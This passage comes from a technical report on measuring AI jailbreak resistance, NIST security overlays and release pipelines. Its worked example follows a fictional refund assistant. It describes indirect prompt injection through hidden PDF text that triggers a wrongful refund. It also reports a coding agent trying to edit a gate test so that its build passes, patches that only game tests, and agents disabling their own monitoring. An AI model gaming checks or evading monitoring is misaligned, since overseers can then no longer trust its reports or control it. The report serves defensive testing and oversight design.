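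- **Measurement validity:** each test must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to measure.

A team needs a threat model to say what a rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues' version includes a rule for what counts as success, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's access and resources) and a goal distribution. The goal distribution describes which harmful things attackers want and how common each one is. For the bank's email assistant, it might contain many attempts to get another customer's statement and very few requests about weapons.

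The judge is the person or program that applies the success rule to answers. A team wants to know how often answers break the rule, but it observes only how often the judge marks them as breaking it.

Attack success rates measure different things if they are based on different numbers of tries. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the chance of at least one success is 39.5%. For the same attack on the same system, one team could correctly report a success rate of 1% per try and another 39.5% over 50 tries.

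Converting between the two figures is harder when a test includes many requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that applying this formula to an average success rate usually gives the wrong answer. If each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of success on each try, about 40 will succeed at least once in 50 tries. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1% per try, but only one request will ever succeed. A team has to keep the results for each request to tell these cases apart.

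Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models. They sent 100 harmful requests under 49 settings that varied the randomness of the answers, and collected 49 answers per request at each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Someone who looked only at that share might have concluded that the settings made each try more dangerous.

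Unequal numbers of tries have affected published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study had collected 392 answers per request for its own attack and picked the most promising, but used a single answer for the rival. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

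A jailbreak measurement can be invalid because of the requests it uses. One widely cited comparison of jailbreaks included ten requests that were supposed to elicit violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the policy and found that answering would clearly violate it for one request, arguably for seven, and not for two. A high success rate on such a set does not show that a system is dangerous.

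A judge can also distort comparisons, even when it is equally accurate on both systems. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On system A, it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. System B looks weaker only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

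In one published example, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%.

### How far version 1.0 meets the conditions

Within the release, the scores measure much the same thing for all eight models, because each faced the same requests, types of attack and success rule. The benchmark averages over individual answers rather than counting a request as broken if any one of several attacks worked. The result therefore doesn't estimate what a persistent attacker could do, since that attacker could try every attack and needs only one to work. The most effective attack category produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, almost twice the overall average.

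A version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B had a slight disadvantage. The team used it to generate one attack and to choose settings for the others, then discovered after the tests that it was also one of the models being evaluated. Maple and colleagues calculate that removing the attack it helped to generate would not change its grade, but this calculation does not account for any effect of using the same model to choose the other attacks' settings.

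The goal distribution is less satisfactory. The team chose requests that some models failed and most handled safely, so the results do not estimate how often a model would fail in real use. Comparisons between hazards are also weak because nobody checked that the 24 requests about violence were as difficult as the 24 about privacy.

The selection process may also have added noise. Every chosen request had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of the 12 screening models, or at least 17%. In the benchmark, though, only three of the 192 answers to requests about violent crime (1.6%) were unsafe before any attack. The eight benchmarked models may be safer than the 12 used for screening. Judging errors could also explain the gap, because a judge that sometimes flags safe answers as unsafe will let some requests through screening by mistake, and those mistakes may not recur in the benchmark.

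The judge is the biggest weakness. In a set of answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The human labels are also limited. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and mostly agreed on the final verdicts, but one person labelled the other 819.

Chouldechova and colleagues' formula shows what such errors do to a result:

reported rate = share of unsafe answers caught × true unsafe rate + share of safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true unsafe rate)

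With these error rates, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe even if every answer were safe. The benchmark's figures are 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the labelled set. The labelled set probably contained more borderline answers and fewer plain refusals. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

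The judge may also make more mistakes on answers to attacks, which Maple and colleagues say are harder to assess. Suppose the true unsafe rate was 10% both with and without attacks, and the judge caught 83.6% of the unsafe answers. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the safe answers to plain requests and 11.4% of the safe answers to attacks, the measured unsafe rates would be 11.1% and 18.6%. These nearly match the published figures, even though the attacks in this example had no effect. The example is extreme, because people also checked answers while the team was choosing attack settings and would probably have noticed if the attacks did nothing. But without separate error rates for the two conditions, we can't tell how much of the gap is real.

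The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, which could easily be due to chance because each model received only 264 plain requests.

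Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They argue that grading against a reference model cancels errors that affect all models equally, but accept that some errors may differ between models. They also withheld each model's results for individual hazards because they could not give proper margins of error. That was sensible, and a buyer should be equally cautious about small differences in the overall results.

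MLCommons called the version 0.5 judge's error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". That judge missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Its successor misses a slightly smaller share of unsafe answers but wrongly flags a larger share of safe ones, though the two judges were tested on different labelled sets, so the change may not mean much. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons had promised a more accurate judge for version 1.0 and a release in early 2026. The warning still seems right for the version released in October.

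### Public requests, hidden attacks and tuning to the test

The original 264 requests are in the public practice set, but MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, which partly protects against developers tuning their systems to the test.

A developer could train a model to refuse the public requests in their original wording. If this cut the unsafe rate from 10% to 2% but left the rate under attack at 20%, the gap would grow from 10 points to 18. The model would look less resilient even though it was no worse under attack. The grade for jailbreak resistance would not change unless the reference model's result did.

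Training a model to refuse anything that looks like a known attack would instead shrink the gap, and could make it negative, but the model might also refuse harmless messages written in a similar style. Without a check for this, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Maple and colleagues recognise this problem and may test for it in future. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that addresses it more directly by measuring how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

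Keeping the attacks secret makes it harder to train systems against them and avoids giving criminals a tested set, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the benchmark. MLCommons keeps the full records for approved reviewers, and one member organisation has examined the attack code. The secrecy has limits, since for version 0.5 Goel and colleagues were privately describing the attacks to the owners of the systems they tested. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but makes the attacks less informative if a later release reuses them.

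MLCommons plans to take the requests for version 1.1 from its private official set. Testing closed models could then expose those requests to the models' developers. Maple and colleagues give control over data retention as one reason for starting with open-weight models.

### Cost to an attacker

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares closed models by the estimated cost of jailbreaking them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 the estimates were $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the likely cost above $14,000 if one exists. Other ways of calculating the cost changed the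 amounts but not the ranking. A team can use the estimates in a threat model by considering whether its likely attackers would spend that much. But they are for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and searches at random, so a skilled attacker might find a jailbreak for less. The estimates also cannot be converted into a success rate or a resilience gap.

### What a comparable result must record

A pipeline can record enough detail about a test for another team to judge whether a comparison is fair, though it can't make the result comparable with every other test. Each row in the table follows from a problem described above.

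| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| **System:** model version, settings, system prompt, filters, permissions and test date | A new filter or a supplier's update can change the rate while the product's name stays the same |
| **Requests:** source, number for each hazard, method of selection, and whether they are public | Easy or harmless requests inflate the success rate, and training on public ones can lower it |
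| **Attacks:** names, versions, settings, whether they adapt to replies, and which models the team used to tune them | An attack tuned on one system puts that system at a disadvantage |
| **Tries:** number per request and the rule for combining them | 1% and 39.5% can describe the same system |
| **Success rule:** a written definition that covers partial answers | An answer can count as a success in one test and a failure in another |
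| **Judge:** version, settings and error rates for each system, with separate rates for plain requests and attacks | Different mistakes can create a difference between equally safe systems |
| **Counts:** the result of every try with and without the attack, and any runs left out | Another team can recalculate the result in its own unit |

Partial answers are a common source of disagreement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts a partly successful jailbreak as a success. Under the MLCommons rule, an answer that describes a crime neutrally and gives only general background counts as safe. The same answer could therefore raise the success rate in one study and lower it in the other.

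Some public results already state their unit clearly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, labels its jailbreak scores as the "chance of a break within one attempt". Readers can see from this label that the scores aren't comparable with a rate for 50 attempts, but they would still need to check which requests and judge were used.

Goel and colleagues give a similar list of records for auditors, including the benchmark version, the judge's configuration, and a log of prompts, answers, times and attack settings, with hashes. The hashes are useful when a team can't publish its attacks. Two teams that already have the same prompts can compare hashes to confirm that neither set has changed, without revealing the prompts. If the prompts are different, the teams learn only that the sets differ, and an independent tester may have to run both.

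Records like these could explain why the bank found 30 successful prompt injections in its email assistant when the supplier had reported 2 in 500 attempts. Suppose they show that both teams tested the same model version with the same success rule and judge, but that the supplier sent 500 different emails once each, while the bank sent 100 emails five times each. Suppose the bank's log also shows that all 30 successes came from six emails, which worked every time.

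The bank can give those six emails to the supplier. If they also work on the supplier's copy, the supplier's 500 emails missed a weakness, and both teams can add the six to their regression tests. If they fail there, the teams should compare the system prompts, filters and permissions to find what the bank set up differently.

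## NIST control overlays and the case for continuous monitoring

The bank and its supplier can trace those six emails only if both kept detailed records, and a voluntary benchmark gives them little reason to. Audits can give them a reason, because many organisations already have to meet the controls on an official list. US federal agencies, for instance, must use SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls from NIST, the US standards body. NIST is now extending that catalogue to AI.

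### What an overlay adds

An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. A January outline for predictive AI (models that score or classify, like the bank's fraud model) describes how NIST writes an overlay (NIST, 2026). NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls, marks the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to a use case. The outline has two use cases, a model that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants.

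The Least Privilege control (AC-06) limits people and programs to the access their work requires. The overlay extends it to the parts of an AI system. Organisations should consider giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, and they should restrict service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. These limits would have prevented LiteLLM's agent platform from holding an owner's token for work that needed far less access.

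The outline discusses 11 controls. Five already belong to NIST's standard set for systems of "moderate impact", and six are additions. It proposes nearly 50 more, including provenance, output filtering and penetration testing. The overlay is meant for organisations that already have the standard set in place, so a start-up without a security programme would have to create one first.

### Mostly still in draft

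NIST is behind schedule. It originally aimed to publish a first overlay draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to June 2026. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October and still offers only the January outline. (The page's title follows a September executive order that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".)

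| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method for the overlays | Outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | Outline, January 2026 |
| IR 8605B | Generative AI | Planned |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Planned |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | Planned |
| IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity outcomes for AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |
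| SP 2400-102 | Taxonomy of attacks | Public draft, 9 November 2026; comments close on 18 December |

NIST hopes to finish all the overlays in 2027, if it has the resources. Agents come last in the planned order, although demand for guidance on them is strong. A NIST request for information on agent security drew more than 500 responses. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists an agent-specific profile or overlay among the most repeated requests, along with limited credentials and monitoring that can undo an agent's actions. NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework offers little guidance on agents, since it covers them only under its general definition of an AI system, as *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out.

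NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as the Cyber AI Profile, is broader than the overlays. It follows the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as managing the credentials of users and services, whereas an overlay names the controls that should achieve them. NIST is still deciding how to include agents. *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of NIST slides from 5 May, contains a sample entry under which organisations would keep secrets in approved vaults and out of code, prompts and configuration files. Three weeks later, someone at LiteLLM committed the configuration file containing the master key, a practice the sample entry would rule out.

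The taxonomy has moved faster, and its 2025 edition already covered some attacks on agents, including indirect prompt injection and, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), hostile prompts that spread from one agent to another. The November draft focuses on agents. NIST (2026) describes a new index of attacks on agentic systems, which accompanies the general index and lets other documents refer to individual attacks. Each control in the January outline cites the identifiers of the attacks it addresses, so the future agent overlay will need identifiers of the same kind. As with MITRE ATLAS, a team that stores these identifiers should also store the edition they came from.

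### From a written control to a record

RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, is a control that a pipeline can largely document by itself. The bank could apply it to the fraud model as follows:

1. **Fill in the blank.** The catalogue leaves each organisation to decide how often to scan. The overlay suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment.
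2. **Turn the answer into a rule.** The bank scans every night and whenever the hash of the weights, the software packages or the pipeline's configuration changes. Treating every changed hash as significant saves an argument about which changes count.
3. **Save a record of each scan.** The pipeline writes down the control's identifier, the hashes, the scanner's version, the time, the findings and the gate's decision, then signs the record.
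4. **Compare the records with what is running.** If the bank deployed 40 versions last year and 39 have a scan dated before deployment, the auditor knows which one to ask about.

A program could do the fourth step if controls and evidence are machine-readable. NIST plans to release the finished overlays in several data formats, and it already maintains one, OSCAL, for controls and assessment results. Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, has also described its index as useful to companies that build compliance-checking products.

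CM-04, Impact Analyses, needs a person to analyse how a change could affect security and privacy. The overlay adds effects on the model's behaviour, because even a minor configuration change could alter it significantly. Suppose a data scientist at the bank adds the free-text "payment reference" to the fraud model's features. The change takes one line and improves accuracy, but somebody has to recognise that it also lets a fraudster try different wordings to make a payment look honest.

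The pipeline can show the reviewer the change and the test results, hold the release until a named person signs an analysis, and reject a signature older than the latest change. It can't verify that the reviewer thought about fraudsters. Checking that the analysis exists would be no better than checking that a model card has a risk section, since tens of thousands of developers on Hugging Face left that section as the default template.

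### Passing an audit without being secure

The best argument for official controls is that somebody already asks for them. If the bank's auditor wants evidence for RA-05, the bank has to scan its models whether or not its engineers care about badges. Of the routes to adoption, buyer demand had the least direct evidence behind it, and the overlays don't change that much yet, because they are voluntary and NIST tells organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The filings show that many respondents want guidance on agents, but organisations that write to NIST about agent security are probably keener than most, and wanting guidance doesn't mean they would refuse to buy without it.

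The objection is that an organisation can satisfy a control and remain easy to attack. SA-15(01), Quality Metrics, comes close to the gate that Gupta and Galinkin wanted. Under the overlay, organisations should not deploy a model that fails their quality metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks. But each organisation defines its own metrics, so a company could set the threshold at 70% of attacks resisted and meet the control with a model that resists 71%.

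LiteLLM's March compromise is more worrying because the compromised tool was the vulnerability scanner. The real scan still ran, so an automatic RA-05 record from that run would have looked fine even though the scanner was stealing the project's publishing credentials. An auditor who also checked AC-06 might have asked why the scanner could read those credentials.

This objection is most damaging when the evidence is just a ticked box. An auditor who can see the 71%, the list of attacks and the number of tries can decide that 71% is too low. Buyers should therefore ask suppliers for the records behind a control as well as a statement that they meet it.

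ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and outside auditors can certify compliance. The Technology Policy Institute found that it was among the frameworks cited in the filings. Buyers can ask for a certificate more easily than they can ask about the overlays. But the certificate covers the organisation's management system, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, so the supplier of the bank's email assistant could hold a valid one even if the assistant still had the weakness that those six emails exposed.

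### The theorem behind NIST's announcement

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. According to the announcement, the proof implies that any AI system can be made to break its rules with the right prompt, but the theorem itself is narrower than that.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, begins with an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. A policy forbids some of these prompts, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts because adding a harmless sentence to one makes another. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. Vassilev proves that for any checker, there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts that it can never verify.

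The statement in question is "every program that prints prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and runs like this:

1. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. Then somebody could write a program that works through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
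3. That program can be short. If *n* is a million, writing *n* down takes 20 bits. The rest, including the checker, stays the same size however large *n* is. Say it takes 100,000 bits.
4. A program of 100,020 bits has now printed a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. That is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

The unverifiable statement is about the length of programs, not whether a guardrail stops a prompt. If a chatbot refuses every message, all prompts are forbidden and the theorem applies in full, yet nothing gets through. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that some prompt always works. To reach that conclusion, Vassilev adds the argument that human language offers limitless ways to disguise a harmful request. This is plausible for any chatbot useful enough to deploy, and Deep and colleagues' automated attacker is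 good evidence for it, but it is an observation about language and current models that the theorem doesn't prove.

It also applies only to defences that have to interpret language. In the announcement, Vassilev says that some prompt could defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system, which goes too far. If the bank's mail server delivers the assistant's messages only to approved addresses, and the assistant can't edit the list, no wording will get a message to anyone else.

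Real models accept prompts of limited length, so they have finitely many possible prompts. Vassilev extends the theorem to these models, but it can then hold for a trivial reason. If short programs can print every forbidden prompt, the statement about program length is false, and a checker that accepts only true statements will reject it. Vassilev counts this as a case where the theorem holds, even though no true statement has gone unverified.

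### What remains of the check before release

The theorem holds regardless of when or how often a team tests its system. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem applies to it too. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that similar limits on verification return when a system modifies itself, or when a more capable system supervises it. Vassilev's paper claims only that updating the rules with newly discovered prompts "may be effective". The proof is therefore a poor reason to prefer monitoring to a single check before release.

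There are better reasons for continuous monitoring than the argument from Gödel. Attackers adapt, suppliers update their models, and a retrained model can behave differently even if its code is the same. SP 800-53 has long had a control for continuous monitoring that doesn't rely on Gödel, and the overlay's schedule for RA-05 already extends beyond release day.

The announcement's practical advice is sound whether or not one accepts the proof. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, updating the guardrails as new attacks appear, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. The wide spread in FAR.AI's estimates suggests that developers can influence this cost a good deal.

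Stopping a bad build still takes the least effort before release, but some results of a pre-release check go out of date sooner than others. A model's hash and the assistant's permissions stay the same until somebody changes them, so the pipeline can recheck them at each change. Attack test results go out of date even if the system doesn't change, so the pipeline also has to run those tests on a schedule.

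Recovery needs testing too. The bank could revoke the assistant's access to email in a drill and time how long it takes to stop sending messages. The October attack on LiteLLM is a reminder that revocation has to happen the same day.

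## A worked pipeline for a customer support assistant

A team combining these methods has to decide when each check runs and what happens when it fails. The shop in this example is fictional, as are its staff, test results and thresholds.

An online kitchenware shop uses an assistant to answer customers' questions. The shop's data scientists fine-tuned an open-weight model on old support conversations, and the assistant looks up answers in the returns policy, product manuals and the customer's own orders. It can already refund an order once the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. The shop now wants it to refund broken items without a return, because posting back a smashed £15 jug costs almost as much as the jug. The customer will describe the damage and attach a photo or PDF, and the assistant will decide whether to give the refund.

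### Where the checks run

Zhou puts checks at four points: on every code change, at integration, before release, and in production. The integration results determine whether a build moves towards production. The shop also reviews designs, because tests of a finished build miss some weaknesses, and it tests the model after each training run.

| When | Check | Owner | Evidence kept | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
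| Design review | Map what the assistant can read and do; write a threat model; choose attacks to test | Security engineer | Signed threat model and diagram | Holds |
| Every change | Test the refund limits; replay attacks that the team has already fixed; compare package hashes with the lock file | Platform engineer | Test log and hashes | Blocks |
| Nightly | Send new attacks to a test copy; scan packages for known flaws | Security engineer | Scan reports with tool versions | Warns |
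| After each training run | Repeat the tests for every earlier defence; ask a set of ordinary questions | Lead data scientist | Hashes of data and weights; old and new results | Holds |
| Before release | Verify signatures; attack the exact build that will go live | Validation tester, who does not build the assistant | Result record | Blocks on a bad signature; holds if too many attacks succeed |
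| In production | Watch refund totals; repeat some attacks; practise switching the tool off | Head of customer service | Refund log, alerts and drill times | Warns, but a daily spending limit pauses the tool |

Zhou suggests full regression and attack testing when a team changes an assistant's purpose, and a smaller set of tests for a minor prompt edit. The refund tool therefore goes through every step, while a reworded greeting would skip the design review. Zhou also recommends that different people build and validate a system. This advice is sensible, but Zhou's framework has not been tested across several organisations and sets no thresholds.

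### The refund tool goes through the pipeline

**Design review.** The security engineer starts by defining the attacker as a customer with an ordinary account who wants money and can upload any file. FRAME's ranking method leaves out prompt injection, so the engineer uses judgement to rank instructions hidden in attachments as the top threat. The draft design lets the assistant choose which card receives a refund. The engineer withholds approval until the developer removes that option, so that refunds can go only to the card used to pay for the order.

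The pipeline's gate runs tests on every change. An AI coding agent, supervised by the developer, writes the assistant's refund tool, which should refund at most £50 per order. A test requests two £50 refunds on the same order, a £120 pan set, and gets both because the code checks each refund separately. The gate blocks the build. The agent then tries to edit the test to accept £100 in refunds, but it doesn't have permission to change the gate's tests. It corrects the code instead, and the next build passes.

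**Training.** The data scientists fine-tune the model on 2,000 conversations about broken goods. Zhou advises seeding test inputs and searchable documents with fictitious personal details, so that a program can detect leaks. The data scientists adapt this advice by planting fictitious addresses in the raw conversations. Their preparation script should remove every address, but somebody skipped it, and the new model repeats a planted address in 6 of 300 attempts. It therefore fails the check and does not move to the next stage. After the data scientists retrain it on clean data, the model repeats none in 300 attempts.

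The scanner runs every night without access to release credentials, as LiteLLM's scanner should have. In one run, it sends the test copy of the assistant a batch of hostile attachments, and an automated judge flags 12 conversations. The security engineer reads them in the morning and finds 11 harmless. In the other, hidden text in a PDF caused the assistant to refund an undamaged kettle. The engineer passes this attack to the validation tester, who writes variants that the developers don't see.

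Before release, the tool runs in shadow mode, which Zhou recommends for high-risk uses. Staff decide each claim as usual, and the shop records what the tool would have done. The validation tester then attacks the build with 300 attachments, two of which produce a wrongful refund.

### The result record

The pipeline writes and signs this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 412, created 9 November 2026 |
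| System version | Assistant 3.8.0, with hashes of the weights, system prompt, refund tool, settings and document index |
| Attack identifier | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection (MITRE ATLAS 2026.05) |
| Threat model | A customer with one account who wants money and can upload files, but can't see the code or edit the shop's documents |
| Tests run | 300 different attachments, one attempt each, none seen by the developers; the same 300 claims without hidden instructions |
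| Failures | 2 wrongful refunds with hidden instructions (0.67%); none without |
| Grader | Refund checker 1.4, which compares the refund log with a list of undamaged items; a person checked 30 results and found no errors |
| Uncertainty | The true rate could be as high as 2.1% (one-sided 95% limit), if the attachments are independent and represent this kind of attack; no estimate for other kinds |
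| Expiry date | 9 December 2026, or earlier if any listed hash changes |
| Decision | Hold, because automatic release requires an upper limit below 1% |

The threat model affects how to interpret the 0.67% rate. A fraudster who made one attempt from each of 200 accounts would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one wrongful refund, if the attempts were independent. The shop therefore can't rely on the low rate alone to limit its losses.

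The shop guessed at the record's 30-day lifetime and should shorten it if the nightly scans keep finding attacks that the last full test missed.

### An exception with an end date

The shop wants the tool running before Christmas. Neither the developer nor the validation tester can waive the result, but Helen Marsh, the head of customer service, can accept the risk because wrongful refunds come out of her budget. She signs this exception:

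> This exception to record 412 allows the refund tool to serve 10% of customers from 10 to 23 November 2026, with limits of £20 per order and £500 a day in total. The developers must submit a build that keeps attachment text away from the assistant by 20 November. The tool switches off at the end of 23 November unless a new build has passed. Signed: Helen Marsh, head of customer service.

The shop can lose at most £7,000 (14 × £500) in wrongful refunds, even if the test badly underestimated the attack, because ordinary code outside the model enforces the daily limit. The switch-off is also automatic, whereas revoking LiteLLM's master key depended on somebody remembering to do it.

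Exceptions apply only to holds. Nobody at the shop can grant an exception for a bad signature or a broken refund limit, because the team can fix either one without judging how much risk is acceptable.

On the sixth day, refunds reach twice their usual level and an alert goes to Marsh, who learns that a courier has dropped a pallet of glasses. The tool keeps running. On 19 November the developers submit a build in which a separate step reads each attachment and passes on only a product code and a type of damage from a fixed list. The validation tester tries 300 new attachments and none succeeds, which puts the upper limit on the attack success rate just under 1%. The other checks pass too, so the gate promotes the build and the tool opens to all customers with the £50 limit. Customers may still get refunds by sending a photo of somebody else's broken jug, a trick that also works on human staff.

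### Which checks should block

Suppose the shop had ten gates that could block a build, and each wrongly failed 2% of sound builds. If the errors were independent, a sound build would pass all ten with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the gates would block about 18% of sound builds. That share would change much only if the errors overlapped heavily. It would be 20% if no two gates failed the same sound build, and 2% if all ten failed the same ones.

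With 50 sound builds a week, the pipeline would wrongly stop about nine. If each took 40 minutes to investigate, the shop would lose about six hours a week.

False alarms also make real ones easier to dismiss. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 builds have a serious flaw and the ten gates catch 18 of them. They would also block 179 of the 980 sound builds, so only one block in 11 would be justified. Engineers would soon learn to rerun failed checks and hope for a pass. Rerunning is particularly risky for attack tests. If an attack works 35% of the time, a single attempt is enough to catch the weakness at that rate, but a rule that blocks a build only when the test fails twice in a row catches it only 12% of the time.

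If the shop let only three gates block builds, each with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they would stop about three sound builds in 1,000. Even if they caught only half of the flawed builds, ten of the 13 blocks would be justified. The shop's other checks would have to catch the remaining ten flawed builds.

The shop blocks when a check of refund limits, package hashes or signatures fails, or when a previously fixed attack works again. It blocks on these checks because they have clear results and should rarely be wrong. The attack tests before release produce an estimate, so a person decides what to do about a bad result. The nightly scans only warn because they use an automated judge, and 11 of the 12 conversations it flagged were false alarms.

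The amount of harm matters too. If the assistant could permanently delete customers' accounts, the shop might reasonably let a check block a build even if the check was wrong 2% of the time. The shop can estimate a check's false alarm rate by running it a few hundred times on a build it has already examined closely, though one build won't reveal every kind of false alarm.

### More changes than people can review

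Holds and warnings are useful only if somebody has time to look at them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that sells customer support software and had set a target of doubling output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

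The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and they may not notice a security weakness until somebody exploits it. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the increase may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in open-source AI projects, where human review declined as evidence of AI automation increased.

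AI reviewers may not reduce the work of code review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up, although those with the heaviest workloads may have been the most likely to use it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more changes and 14% more comments on each one.

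Newman and colleagues' respondents preferred to move work to code authors and tools before a human review starts, for instance by having authors respond to an AI review first. They also tended to agree that authors now discuss designs less before submitting code. The shop's design review requires that discussion for changes like the refund tool. For other changes, He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which can go through without human review.

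People also find security flaws faster than they fix them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws that its models found in open-source software, and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. Some of the rest are recent and will probably be fixed later. If the shop blocked every build containing a package with an unfixed flaw, it might never release anything. The nightly scan therefore issues a warning instead of blocking the build, and the security engineer decides whether an attacker could reach the flaw through the assistant.

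Some reports are also wrong. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. VulnCheck is a critic of Anthropic's project, and this is a small sample from one program. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but maintainers have to check the scanner's reports themselves, and a team that connects such a scanner to its pipeline should expect to do the same.

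### Who may change a gate

AI agents already edit pipelines. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examines 8,031 proposals in which agents changed configuration files on GitHub. Pipeline configuration accounted for 3.25% of the agents' changes. People accepted 68% of the proposals that changed a pipeline, compared with 72% of the others. Builds succeeded about equally often in both groups, so Ghaleb concludes that the agents' pipeline changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. A successful build is weak evidence for a security gate to rely on, because the configuration determines which checks the build has to pass, and deleting a failing test also makes the build succeed.

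An agent can also pass a test without solving the problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious, complex flaws. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Results might be better with newer models or easier flaws. OpenAI has also reported that its agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

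The person or agent who writes a change must therefore not be able to alter the gate that the change has to pass. A developer with no bad intentions might also raise the limit in a failing test just to finish work for the day.

The shop keeps the gate's tests, thresholds and graders in a separate repository. Only the security engineer and the validation tester can change them, and each needs the other's approval. The coding agent has its own account, because an agent that uses a person's credentials also gets that person's permissions. Any change to a threshold sends an alert to somebody outside both teams. The owner's account needs similar protection, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed.

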